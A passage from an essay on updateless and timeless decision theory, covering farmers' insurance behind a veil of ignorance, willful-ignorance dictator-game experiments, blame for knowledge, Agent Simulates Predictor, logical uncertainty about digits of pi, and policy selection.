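The farmers' priors must also leave out the forecast. Suppose an earlier public forecast had already given Carla an 80% chance of being lucky, and both farmers' priors include it. Not sharing is now worth 8 to Carla and 2 to David, so she will insist on at least 64% of whatever grows, and he will accept anything above 4%. They can still insure each other, but not with an equal split. If their priors include the final forecast as well, the lucky farmer's prior assigns zero probability to the world in which that farmer would benefit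 from sharing, so that farmer keeps everything.

Carla and David don't need to have met before the forecast, as long as both can work out what they would have agreed to without it. In the discussion of Dai's case, one participant explained that agents in different possible worlds can coordinate by setting aside the knowledge they don't have in common. They choose a joint strategy, and each then uses its own knowledge to find its part. Although the forecast is public, the David who would share with Carla lives in a world where the forecast named him, so they both must set it aside.

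That is easy when the farmers are alike. Suppose instead that Carla would harvest 100 sacks in a good year and David only 60. Without sharing, their expected utilities are 5 and 3.87. Dividing every harvest equally would give each of them 6.27. Dividing it in proportion to their good-year harvests would give Carla 7.01 and David 5.43. Both rules leave both farmers better off than not sharing, and both look fair. But if Carla would share only with somebody who accepts the proportional rule, and David only with somebody who accepts equal division, neither shares. Their demands conflict in the same way as those of two bargainers with different ideas of fairness.

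*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this choice of a compromise as a central problem. The paper is about cooperation between similar agents who have different values and live in parts of a large universe that can't affect one another. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

### Insurance sold too late

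If Carla should ignore a forecast, perhaps she should also ignore having been born on good land, or with her talents and values. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. An agent that was updateless about everything would go further and act as if it had itself made bargains behind such a veil.

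In *Acausal trade*, a series of posts about cooperation between agents that can't affect each other, Armstrong (2017) argues that an existing agent has nothing to gain from honouring bargains it would have made before it existed. He accepts that a CDT agent should change its decision theory to profit from problems like Newcomb's. He also thinks any reasonable agent should become one that pays in counterfactual mugging, if it thinks of this early enough. But no agent can adopt a policy before it exists. Suppose Omega tells someone that they had a 50% chance of being born as another person, with values they consider stupid. Serving those values would leave them worse off at every point in their life. Armstrong compares the bargain to insurance that always arrives too late.

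This objection applies to Carla if she first thinks about sharing after she learns that she will be lucky, but not to farmers who resolved to share before they heard the forecast. Armstrong says that an agent in a position equivalent to Carla's "lucked out" and has no reason to undo its luck.

Armstrong points out that an agent who refuses these bargains would never profit by changing its mind. A defender of UDT can answer that he counts only the profit to an agent that already knows who it is, but this will persuade only someone who already accepts that the prior should govern the choice. Armstrong adds that even if ideal FDT agents would accept the bargains, humans needn't behave like them or build agents that do.

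He also describes three situations in which the bargain could benefit the agent. In the first, many other agents have committed themselves to it and enforce it. Farmers could, for example, refuse to insure anyone who had kept all of a good harvest, and a lucky CDT farmer who valued next year's insurance enough would then share too. In the second, the agent can't tell whether it is a simulation taking part in the negotiations. In the third, the other possible worlds are real and the agent cares about what happens in them.

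That last exception affects Dai's agents differently from the farmers. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many such lotteries, with the coin landing heads in some and tails in others. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips wherever they are, so if its decision is linked to those of distant staple maximisers, handing over control here goes with more paperclips elsewhere. Carla cares only about her own grain, so she gains nothing when a lucky farmer on another planet shares with an unlucky neighbour.

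People discussing Dai's post disagreed about whether such distant cases should count at all. One thought that a good decision theory should cooperate in all such lotteries, since about half go each way. Another replied that this solves a different problem, in which one divides all the prizes at once, and that in the single case as stated the winner should keep everything.

Anyone who accepts bargains made behind the veil of ignorance must also decide how much each possible agent counts. Elsewhere in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong imagines "waiting souls" who negotiate before the universe begins. If they all count equally, an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing has as much influence as one that is certain to exist, but loses all of it if that chance falls to zero. He therefore prefers weights that avoid this jump.

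Armstrong contrasts the waiting souls with agents that join an agreement only if they still gain after seeing who is in it. The lucky farmer would be one of these. The more such agents there are, and the more their standards of fairness differ, the fewer bargains remain. Armstrong's objection therefore seems hard to answer for inborn differences, unless the agent cares about more than its own life. It is much weaker when a forecast arrives in the middle of life, because the farmers had time beforehand to become people who share.

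### A race in which knowledge adds risk

Public information can also increase a danger that everyone shares. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can move faster by cutting its safety precautions. Suppose there are two teams, each of which considers losing as bad as a disaster. Their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and dropping all precautions effectively adds 1 point to a team's capability. The model's formulas then give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, a third if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. The risk rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private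 knowledge only when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, teams may discover that they are far apart and so have less reason to compete, and this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close. Openness also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities for a while. One might infer from the farmers' case that updateless teams would take the precautions they would have chosen in ignorance, whatever they learned about one another. None of these models shows this, and it requires the same link between policies, because a team that is slightly behind gains by cutting its precautions unless its rival's restraint depends on its own.

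## What does it say about staying ignorant to avoid duty or blame?

People sometimes avoid learning a fact because knowing it would give them a duty. Someone with several sexual partners may put off getting tested for an infection, because after a positive result he would have to tell them or be blamed for knowingly putting them at risk. If he never takes the test, people can blame him only for not finding out, which they often consider less serious. An official may avoid asking whether her staff are breaking a rule, because if she knew they were, she would have to punish them or be seen to tolerate it.

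The psychologist Robert Kurzban explains that people in such cases avoid being seen to know about a problem because others would then expect them to deal with it, and they would be worse off whether they dealt with it or ignored it. The former American military policy of "don't ask, don't tell" required this kind of ignorance. It forbade soldiers to reveal their sexuality and forbade commanders, who would have had to discharge gay soldiers, to ask about it.

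### Dictators who could choose not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this behaviour with a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both will get and the other has no say. The dictator chose between options A and B in one of two games. The dictator's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Conflicting interests | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|
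| **A** | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| **B** | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

In the baseline condition, dictators knew they were playing the game with conflicting interests. In another condition, they knew their own payoffs and that the two games were equally likely, and could click a button to find out which one they were playing. A dictator who didn't click could take $6 without knowing whether this cost the other player $4.

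Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, list the original results beside those of their own replication. In the original baseline, 74% of dictators chose the fair option, B. When the other player's payoffs were hidden, 56% of dictators across both games clicked to reveal them, and only 37% of those in the conflicting game chose B. In that game, three quarters of those who clicked chose B, while everyone who didn't click took the $6. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

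Some dictators may have avoided clicking because it took a little effort and delayed the payment. People also tend to judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act. Larson and Capra therefore gave each dictator two folders, one that revealed the other player's payoffs and one that didn't, so that both choices took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that the experimenters never learned who had chosen what. Even so, 53% of dictators chose not to know, and the share of fair choices in the conflicting game fell from 78% to 22%. But only 27 dictators took part, so these percentages are very rough.

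*Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, provides much better evidence. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. According to Medical Xpress (2023), 40% of people chose not to learn the consequences of their actions, and people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when told the consequences than when they could remain ignorant. The effect is therefore real, but less than half the size of the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

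The effect of letting people stay ignorant also varies. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two thirds of participants stayed ignorant, and the option of ignorance increased selfish choices by about 21 percentage points, or 32 when the other person supported the same party. But in a similar experiment by Lind and colleagues, 78% of dictators chose to see the payoffs, and hiding them did not significantly change how many chose selfishly. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* looked for the effect among people who could take bribes. It suggests that in some settings taking the largest bribe may not break a strong social norm, so people have less need of an excuse.

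People also avoid information for reasons other than excusing selfishness. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, about 23% of participants stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity. About 20% did so when their own money wasn't at stake but they had to choose between fairness and efficiency, and 13% did so when they faced neither condition.

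### When avoiding a test means defecting

Some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas in which staying ignorant is the defecting move. Suppose two people are about to become partners, and each can take a test and act responsibly on the result. Doing so costs the tester 1 and is worth 3 to the other person:

| | B tests | B avoids the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A avoids the test** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

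A gets 1 more by avoiding the test, whatever B does. Two CDT agents therefore avoid it and get 0 each, when they could have got 2.

Two TDT agents who know that they run the same computation both take the test. Suppose instead that A assigns probability *s* to B running the same computation, and thinks B's choice is otherwise unrelated to A's. A then loses 1 by testing and gains 3*s* on average, so A should test if *s* is greater than one third. The number of unrelated people who get tested doesn't matter, because A loses the same amount by testing however many there are.

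When ignorance would let an agent avoid duty or blame, timeless and updateless decision theory don't help the agent learn the fact and still keep that benefit. The agent would gain only at a partner's expense, and similar agents do better by giving up that gain.

The numbers in the table are averages taken before anyone has seen a result. Suppose that taking the test has no downside in itself and that one person in ten is infected. An infected person who warns their partner loses 10, perhaps because the partner leaves, and the partner gains 30. The average loss is 1 and the average gain is 3. If a clinic automatically passes on the results, each person makes only one decision, whether to take the test, and TDT is enough to recommend taking it.

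If people see their own results first, a TDT agent that updates on a positive result will keep quiet. It would lose 10 by giving a warning, and its partner has only a one in ten chance of also being infected and facing the same decision, so it expects to gain at most 3 from the link between their decisions. A UDT agent still compares the average loss of 1 with the average gain of 3, so it gives the warning. As with the lucky farmer, updating makes the agent ignore the possibilities in which its policy would have benefited it.

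The dictator game is different because the other player makes no choice, so a selfish TDT agent that knows it is the dictator takes the $6. But Larson and Capra had participants draw slips of paper to decide who would be the dictator. Suppose two selfish players are certain to have the same policy. Before the draw, a policy of taking $6 without looking is worth ½ × $6 + ½ × $3 = $4.50 to each, since the other player gets either $1 or $5. A policy of looking, and then choosing whichever option gives the other player $5, is worth ½ × $5.50 + ½ × $5 = $5.25, so UDT agents would look.

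### Are real people similar enough?

Real partners probably don't often reach the threshold of one third. The dictators in the original experiment had the same instructions and payoffs, yet 56% looked and 44% didn't, so they can't all have been running the same computation. Some of them may still have reasoned alike, but nobody can reliably say how many, since Yudkowsky had no complete account of loosely correlated computations. Two people may also make the same choice for different reasons, which isn't the kind of link TDT requires.

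EDT requires only a correlation, but that can be weak too. Suppose an EDT agent thinks the share of people who get tested is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability that its partner will test is then two thirds if the agent tests and one third if it doesn't, which is just enough to make testing as good as not testing. But once the agent has seen what 30 other people did, its own choice changes that probability by only about three percentage points, so it avoids the test.

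Someone who decides to get tested after reading about TDT is similar mainly to other people who reasoned the same way. If those people make up a tenth of possible partners, someone who gets tested loses 1 and gains back 0.3. TDT therefore gives most selfish people no reason to get tested.

Other reasons to take the test are easier to find. A person who cares about a partner's welfare more than a third as much as their own will take it whatever the partner does. Two selfish people can also agree to show each other their results before they go any further. Each then chooses between payoffs of 2 and 0, so even a CDT agent takes the test.

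### When people punish the knowledge itself

The official's problem is harder. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her staff are breaking the rule, and that any wrongdoing will eventually come to light. If she knows about it, she loses 5 by reporting it and 8 in blame by keeping quiet. If she never asked, people excuse her and she loses nothing.

If she asks, her best policy is to report what she finds, which loses her 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average. She loses nothing by not asking, so the value of asking is −1. No policy can change this, because she loses at least 5 however she responds to bad news. If she does nothing about the bad news, she behaves exactly as she would have in ignorance, but loses 8. The proof that an updateless agent can't lose by learning depends on the assumption that the same policy brings the same payoff whether or not the agent is informed. That assumption is false here,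 so a UDT official doesn't ask.

Making her policy public wouldn't help the official, though it can help against threats. The people who blame her can already see that she did nothing, and they blame her more because she knew. Finding out secretly would help her, since Trimmer and colleagues point out that this kind of ignorance is useful only if others might be able to tell that someone has looked. But she would also have to be able to lie convincingly about having read the file.

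Trimmer and colleagues contrast this with ignorance that protects people from their own mistakes. Someone who can't help misusing a fact could in principle become better at handling it, and would then have no reason to avoid it. Trimmer and colleagues think no such improvement is possible when the benefit of ignorance comes from what others see. That is true of the official but not in general, because the informed player in Osborne's game can avoid the loss if the other player can read its policy.

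A person may also blame himself. A dictator could look and then take the $6 anyway, but he might feel guilty. If he would give up more than $1 to avoid that guilt, he will choose B in the conflicting game, so he gets an average of $5.50 if he looks and $6 if he doesn't. He would pay up to 50 cents not to know. Whether UDT can help depends on what makes him feel guilty. If he feels guilty about knowingly harming someone, no policy lets him look and then take the $6 in the conflicting game without guilt. If he feels guilty about being willing to take the money whatever it costs the other player, he feels just as guilty without looking, so staying ignorant doesn't help him.

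Trimmer and colleagues describe a model of the first kind by Grossman and Van der Weele, in which a person forgets how much he cares about others and later works it out from what he did and what he knew at the time. Taking the money after seeing the harm would show him that he is selfish, while taking it without looking would leave him unsure. Some moderately generous people therefore don't look and then act selfishly. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original experiment did not clearly distinguish between three possible explanations: guilt, fear of looking bad to others, and a belief that the norm of fairness is weaker in such situations.

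People who seem to be punished for knowing something are sometimes punished for an act instead. Daniel Merenstein, an American doctor, studied the evidence on a prostate cancer screening test and explained its benefits and harms to a patient, who declined it. The patient later developed advanced cancer, sued, and won damages. Trimmer and colleagues use the case to show how ignorance of the evidence can protect doctors. But a doctor who read the evidence and still ordered the test for everyone would have been equally safe from this lawsuit. Ignorance would only have spared that doctor from feeling bad about ordering a test that often leads to harmful treatment.

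A similar distinction applies to their example of two countries that face public pressure to intervene in a war if anyone finds evidence of chemical weapons. Each gets 50 if both stay out, 30 if both intervene, and 0 if only one does. If they have agreed to intervene whenever they find evidence, neither wants to look. Going by these payoffs alone, they could look and both stay out, since that still brings them 50 each. They need ignorance only if the public would punish a government that knew about the weapons and did nothing. (The payoffs leave out the people being attacked, who would presumably want somebody to look.)

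### Is it fair to punish an agent for knowing?

Supporters of TDT and UDT usually claim only that these theories do best in fair problems, where payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it decides. The official's problem is plausibly unfair if a colleague tells her the news before she can stop him, because people then blame her for what she knows. But if she can decide whether to ask, asking is one of the things she does, and any other official who asks will face the same blame. UDT then recommends not asking, which is the best advice available. Her case is therefore consistent with the claim that UDT does best in fair problems, but it counts against the stronger claim that an updateless agent never needs to avoid a fact.

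Yudkowsky makes an exception for perverse agents, who punish knowledge and lose by doing so. A person who blames a partner more for hiding a positive test result than for never getting tested fits this exception, because they give possible partners a reason to avoid the test. But not everyone who punishes knowledge loses by it. A public that blames officials more for wrongdoing they knew about may gain overall, because the extra blame discourages deliberate wrongdoing.

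MacAskill objects that the definition of fairness is imprecise. It may also have been chosen to suit the theory, because Arbital gives each theory its own class of fair problems. Counterfactual mugging, for example, is fair for UDT but not for a version of TDT that updates. A defender of CDT could likewise count a problem as fair only if the payoffs depend on what the agent's act causes. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, so doing badly on it would not count against CDT.

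The best reply is that UDT's class of problems is much wider. It includes every problem in which payoffs depend only on an act's effects, and those in which they depend on a prediction of what the agent would do. It leaves out problems that treat differently agents who would always act alike, and no theory can protect its followers against those. The boundary therefore isn't arbitrary, but this doesn't show that the problems people face fall inside it. People often care about why someone acted, and may think less of a friend who helped them only after a careful calculation.

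### Blaming people for what they should have known

An obvious remedy is to stop rewarding ignorance. American law sometimes holds people responsible for what they "knew or should have known", so someone who could easily have found out can't use ignorance as an excuse.

Suppose people apply this standard to the official and blame her as much for wrongdoing she should have discovered as for knowing neglect. She then loses an average of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 by not asking, but still only 1 by asking and reporting, so she should ask. The penalty for avoidable ignorance can be lower than the penalty for knowing neglect, as long as it is more than the 5 she loses by reporting.

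The standard is less effective if the wrongdoing might never come to light. When the chance of discovery is below 62.5%, the expected blame for keeping quiet is less than 5, so she would keep quiet even if she knew. Asking then neither helps nor hurts her, because an informed official can once again do what an ignorant one would do, with the same consequences for her. This holds for both CDT and UDT officials, so changing how people assign blame solves the problem for everyone, while changing the official's decision theory does not solve it.

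It is hard to decide what somebody should have known. Thirteen percent of participants stayed ignorant when they had nothing to gain, which suggests that ignorance is often not a sign of selfishness. A strict standard may also make people avoid places where they might have to help. Someone who would be legally required to help a stranger slumped on a bench, and would be blamed for failing to notice him, may take another street.

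Another suggestion is to excuse people who know about a problem and don't act, so that they have no reason to avoid finding out. This would work badly for the official, who could then ask without penalty but would never report anything. It works better with people who will do the right thing once they know what it is. In the original dictator experiment, 74% of those who were told the payoffs gave up a dollar for a stranger, even though nobody would have punished them for keeping it.

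## Can an agent know too much mathematics?

The official could protect herself by not asking, because the fact that would harm her was in somebody else's file. But an agent may also be able to work out a harmful fact by calculation alone, in which case it can stay ignorant only by not doing the calculation.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent follows UDT and can run the predictor's entire program before choosing. The predictor knows only the agent's decision theory and computing power, and it forecasts the agent's choice from these without running a copy of the agent.

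Once the agent has run the program, it knows the forecast as a mathematical fact, and no policy can change the result of a finished calculation. The agent therefore takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. But the predictor can follow this argument without simulating anyone, so it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty.

A less powerful agent that follows the same theory can't run the predictor's program. It knows only that the forecast will match its policy, so it takes box B alone and gets $1,000,000. The more powerful agent would therefore pay up to $999,000 for a slower computer, as long as the predictor knew about the change.

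This story is consistent, though some people find it contradictory because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the forecast as independent of it. The forecast is correct, and so is the agent's calculation of it. The agent is mistaken about a choice it doesn't make, because it concludes that box B would still have been empty if it had decided to take only that box.

Vladimir Slepnev published a formal version in 2011, and a later one helps to locate the mistake. In the later version, the agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The agent and the predictor use different axioms. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a stronger set that can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything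 false.

If the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and the agent uses ZFC, the agent can prove that the predictor will forecast its act correctly. It therefore proves that taking only box B yields $1,000,000, and takes only that box. If they swap axioms and the agent can search through much longer proofs than the predictor can, the agent can trace everything the predictor does and prove that box B is empty, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor is reliable. The first proof it finds is that taking both boxes yields $1,000. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles* gets the same two results for imaginary machines that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop.

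Computing power therefore harms an agent here only if the agent can simulate the predictor but can't prove that the predictor is reliable. The argument that such an agent is right to take both boxes would be more convincing if the agent were merely unsure what taking one box would bring, but it has a proof that taking one box would bring nothing.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always use less. Another participant in that discussion doubted this was always possible, because an opponent might not trust the agent to hold back. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. A person who expects a UDT agent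 to predict her choice writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a much earlier digit. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in the even case. If the agent hasn't calculated the digit and has no reason to think Omega chose it for being even, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once the agent has calculated the digit, paying is worth −$100.

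UDT as Dai first stated it doesn't settle what to do. When a coin lands tails, the agent's prior still gives some weight to a coherent world in which it landed heads. But no coherent world has an odd 10,000th digit, so an agent with unlimited computing power would give such a world no weight from the beginning and would refuse to pay.

An agent with limited computing power can start out uncertain about the digit, but it is hard to say what its prior is. By the usual rules of probability, anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything that follows from them, including the digit. The agent would also find it hard to return to its earlier uncertainty after finding a proof. With a coin, it can calculate what it would have thought before seeing the result, because a formula gives the prior probability of heads. But with the digit, if it calculates how well a policy would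 do on average, it may repeat the steps that produce the digit.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post by Slepnev, explained the difference by what an agent learns. UDT assumes that the agent already knows the whole collection of possible worlds, so it learns from observations only where it is in that collection. But it learns something about the collection itself from a proof. This also explains why the problem disappears if Omega picks the position of the digit at random. The possible worlds then differ in which digit Omega asks about, not in the value of pi, and UDT recommends paying as it does with a coin.

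### Can an impossible world be a reason to pay?

Slepnev's argument for paying even when the position is fixed concerns an AI system that must write a program to replace it:

1. The program will face Omega's offer and will be able to calculate the digit. The AI system can't calculate it, but will receive whatever the program wins or loses.
2. The only thing the system has to decide is whether the program should pay if asked.
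3. Deciding that it should pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. A system that makes sensible bets on digits it can't calculate accepts this bet, so it writes a program that pays.

If the system would refuse to pay after calculating the digit, it would want a successor that reasons differently. To avoid this, it must forever act on its original probabilities for mathematical statements. Slepnev found this conclusion startling. Such an agent might have to make sacrifices for copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4.

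The problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done after checking the digit and finding it even, but a correct check could never give that result. Nesov suggested that Omega could replace the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit with the answer "even", and see whether the altered program pays. One critic asked what would happen if the statement were that 1 is even. He argued that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do in that case, so the answer would depend on how Omega had been programmed. Nesov replied that Omega can change a digit of pi fairly cleanly because it affects few of the agent's other beliefs, while changing whether 1 is even would affect almost everything the agent knows.

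Slepnev came to favour a different rule, based on the lengths of proofs. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, Omega can prove both that the agent would pay if it were even and that the agent wouldn't. Omega could go by the shorter proof. For a simple agent that pays when asked, the proof that it would pay is short, while a proof that relies on the digit being odd must include a long calculation. The rule may not give a sensible answer if the digit is very easy to calculate, but then few agents would have been uncertain about it. That seems right to me, because Slepnev's argument applies only to an agent that could once have accepted the bet without knowing the digit.

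### Letting an earlier stage decide

Demski proposed a method called policy selection, in which an early stage of the agent's reasoning picks the policy that a later stage must follow. It uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a simulated market. Traders in the market bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. They become more accurate the longer the market runs. The agent proceeds as follows:

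1. It runs the market for a short time and records the prices.
2. It lists some policies, each of which is a program that takes the market's later prices and returns an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate how well each policy would do, and picks the best.
4. It runs the market for much longer.
5. It feeds the later prices into the policy and performs the act that the policy returns.

Suppose that when the agent picks its policy, the market price still implies an even chance that the 10,000th digit is odd. At those odds, the expected value of paying Omega is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, so the agent picks a policy of paying and follows it even after the price reflects the correct answer. If the agent also expects a chance to bet on the digit, its policy will include waiting for the later prices and betting on the correct answer. It therefore uses what it learns when this helps,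 and otherwise acts as if it hadn't learned it.

The method also works in Agent Simulates Predictor if the predictor has enough computing power to follow the early stage, though not the later one. The predictor then responds to the policy the agent picks at the early stage. From the early prices, the agent can't tell what the forecast is, but it can tell that the forecast will match its policy, so it picks a policy of taking only box B. Later it simulates the predictor, sees that the million is there, and still leaves the thousand. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take only box B just over 95% of the time, which yields an average of almost $1,000,050.

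Demski calls policy selection a "dirty hack" and describes a case that he thinks it fails. An agent sometimes acts at random in order to learn. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, but not if the agent crosses on purpose. An agent that reasons about its own proofs can convince itself that it would cross only as an experiment, and then it refuses to cross on purpose. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this reasoning, because the agent has more time to think on later problems, and even its early stage eventually finds the same argument. Demski had not checked the proof in detail.

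A more general difficulty is deciding when to pick the policy. Suppose the market takes 60 seconds to find one digit of pi and 5 seconds to find another, and its prices are nonsense for the first 10 seconds. The agent can handle a mugging that uses the slower digit by picking its policy after 30 seconds. For the faster digit, it would have to pick within the first 5 seconds, while prices are still nonsense, and might choose something disastrous. Demski accepts this trade-off and gives no general rule for when to pick.

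A very early stage could decide which later stage should pick the policy. This adds protection against learning too much, but gives more power to the stage that knows least. Another researcher who discussed the idea thought no arrangement of stages could remove the trade-off. Some choices may work well in the world as it is, but an agent can't know in advance which facts it will later wish it had ignored.

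### Does this replace ignorance or imitate it?

Nesov has remarked that updateless decisions are made by agents who know less. In the original form of UDT, the agent picks its policy from a position of maximal ignorance. An agent that knew so little couldn't calculate a good policy, or perhaps even write one down, so a real agent must decide how much to forget. In Nesov's view, this means choosing which less informed agent to obey.

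This describes policy selection well, since the agent really does have an ignorant stage and really does follow its instructions. But an agent that was ignorant throughout would do worse. Suppose an agent will face both Omega's offer and a quiz that pays $1,000 for saying correctly whether the same digit is odd or even. The following values are averages from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know the digit:

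| Agent | Omega's offer | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns the digit | $4,950 | $500 | $5,450 |
| Learns it and updates | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Picks a policy first, then learns it | $4,950 | $1,000 | $5,950 |

An agent that picks its policy first can therefore get all the benefits of ignorance and also benefit from knowing the digit. With an ordinary coin, an updateless agent can even choose its policy after seeing the result, because it can still calculate with the old odds. With a digit of pi, however, it needs a stage of reasoning that hasn't found the answer. It can choose before it calculates, or rerun its early stage if it has kept the program. A person who has worked out the digit can't do either. The proof that an updateless agent never loses by learning assumes that the agent can evaluate policies by its prior, which in these cases requires real ignorance at some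 point.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

In the discussion of Soto's views on updatelessness, one participant suggested that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but accept whatever it calculates. Such an agent would never have a principled reason to distrust clear thinking. It would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss, but it would lose money in muggings that use digits of pi. He doubted these would be common and thought the agent could build another agent to deal with them.

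Soto replied that no sharp line separates calculations from observations. The participant thought an agent could draw the line for itself by treating anything it computes internally as a calculation. But suppose two agents learn the 10,000th digit of pi, one by calculating it and the other by reading it in a printed table. Under this rule, the first would refuse to pay Omega and the second might pay, although they know the same thing. Soto also worried that other agents might not accept the rule and might exploit those who did.

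The rule is simple and would probably work well most of the time. But anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that an agent never needs to avoid learning a fact. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that follows the rule would gain $999,000 by being unable to calculate the forecast.

### Updating on nothing

Slepnev's argument about successors favours being updateless about calculations too. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski, who had long defended UDT, raised doubts about going this far. His main example has Omega come back every week and ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week.

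UDT recommends paying every time, because the odds in the prior never change. Over 50 years, the agent pays $260,000 and would have received $26 million if the coin had landed the other way. Some people who discussed the essay were happy with this. Demski expects others to start feeling foolish after a hundred weeks, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

Demski's other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents that would behave on Earth as if they had updated. Suppose the prior gives a 1% chance of living there and a 99% chance of living on Earth and meeting Omega once. Paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, so refusing is the better policy if the lizards' reward exceeds $490,050. As with the rival predictor No-mega, the agent must consider someone it hasn't met. He argues that a UDT agent will keep this policy however much evidence it gets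 that it lives on Earth. An agent that updates would stop caring about the lizards, but a UDT agent with a broad enough prior might spend its life obeying imaginary beings.

In the comments on the LessWrong version, *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one reader replied that ordinary agents have the same problem. Someone might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, but a reasonable prior would make such beings very unlikely. Demski agreed, but thinks the problem is much worse for UDT. Another reader suggested that for every world of lizards that reward an act, there might be another whose lizards punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but he doubts that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out.

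### Revising the prior

An agent could revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed, rather than updating on everything or on nothing. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin were concerned that AI systems in commitment races might bind themselves before thinking of everything relevant. In their proposal, when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

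They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her. She gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she alone swerves, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks he will swerve if he predicts that she will go straight whatever he does, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees him going straight, and it occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If the revised prior probability that he is crazy is *c*, going straight is worth −10*c* and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if *c* is more than 10%.

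A normal driver who foresees this can go straight on purpose, so that Alice thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by sticking to her original policy. Macé and colleagues also define a version of their rule that ignores a new possibility whenever taking it into account would let others exploit the agent. They prefer the version that can be exploited. If *c* is 50%, Alice expects −5 if she can't be exploited and −1 if she swerves.

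By her revised prior, thinking of crazy drivers never lowers Alice's expected payoff. If *c* is above 10%, she swerves, because avoiding a crash with the crazy drivers is worth losing 1 to the normal ones. If *c* is lower, she goes straight as before. But when she swerves and the other driver turns out to be normal, she does worse in that game than if the idea had never occurred to her.

A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value by the prior it now thinks it should have had. This is reasonable, but it requires a good way to choose that prior. Under Reverse Bayesianism, becoming aware of new possibilities shouldn't change the relative probabilities of old ones. For example, if Alice thought that 60% of drivers were calm and 40% were nervous, and now thinks that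 20% are crazy, the other figures should become 48% and 32%. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that this principle sometimes gives the wrong results and that no plausible restriction would fix it.

Macé and colleagues leave mathematical uncertainty for later work. Under their rule, an agent doesn't have to refuse Omega merely because it has calculated a digit, since it always knew that the digit might be odd or even. But the agent still needs a prior for the digit, and a way to consult that prior after finding the answer.

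### Learning slowly

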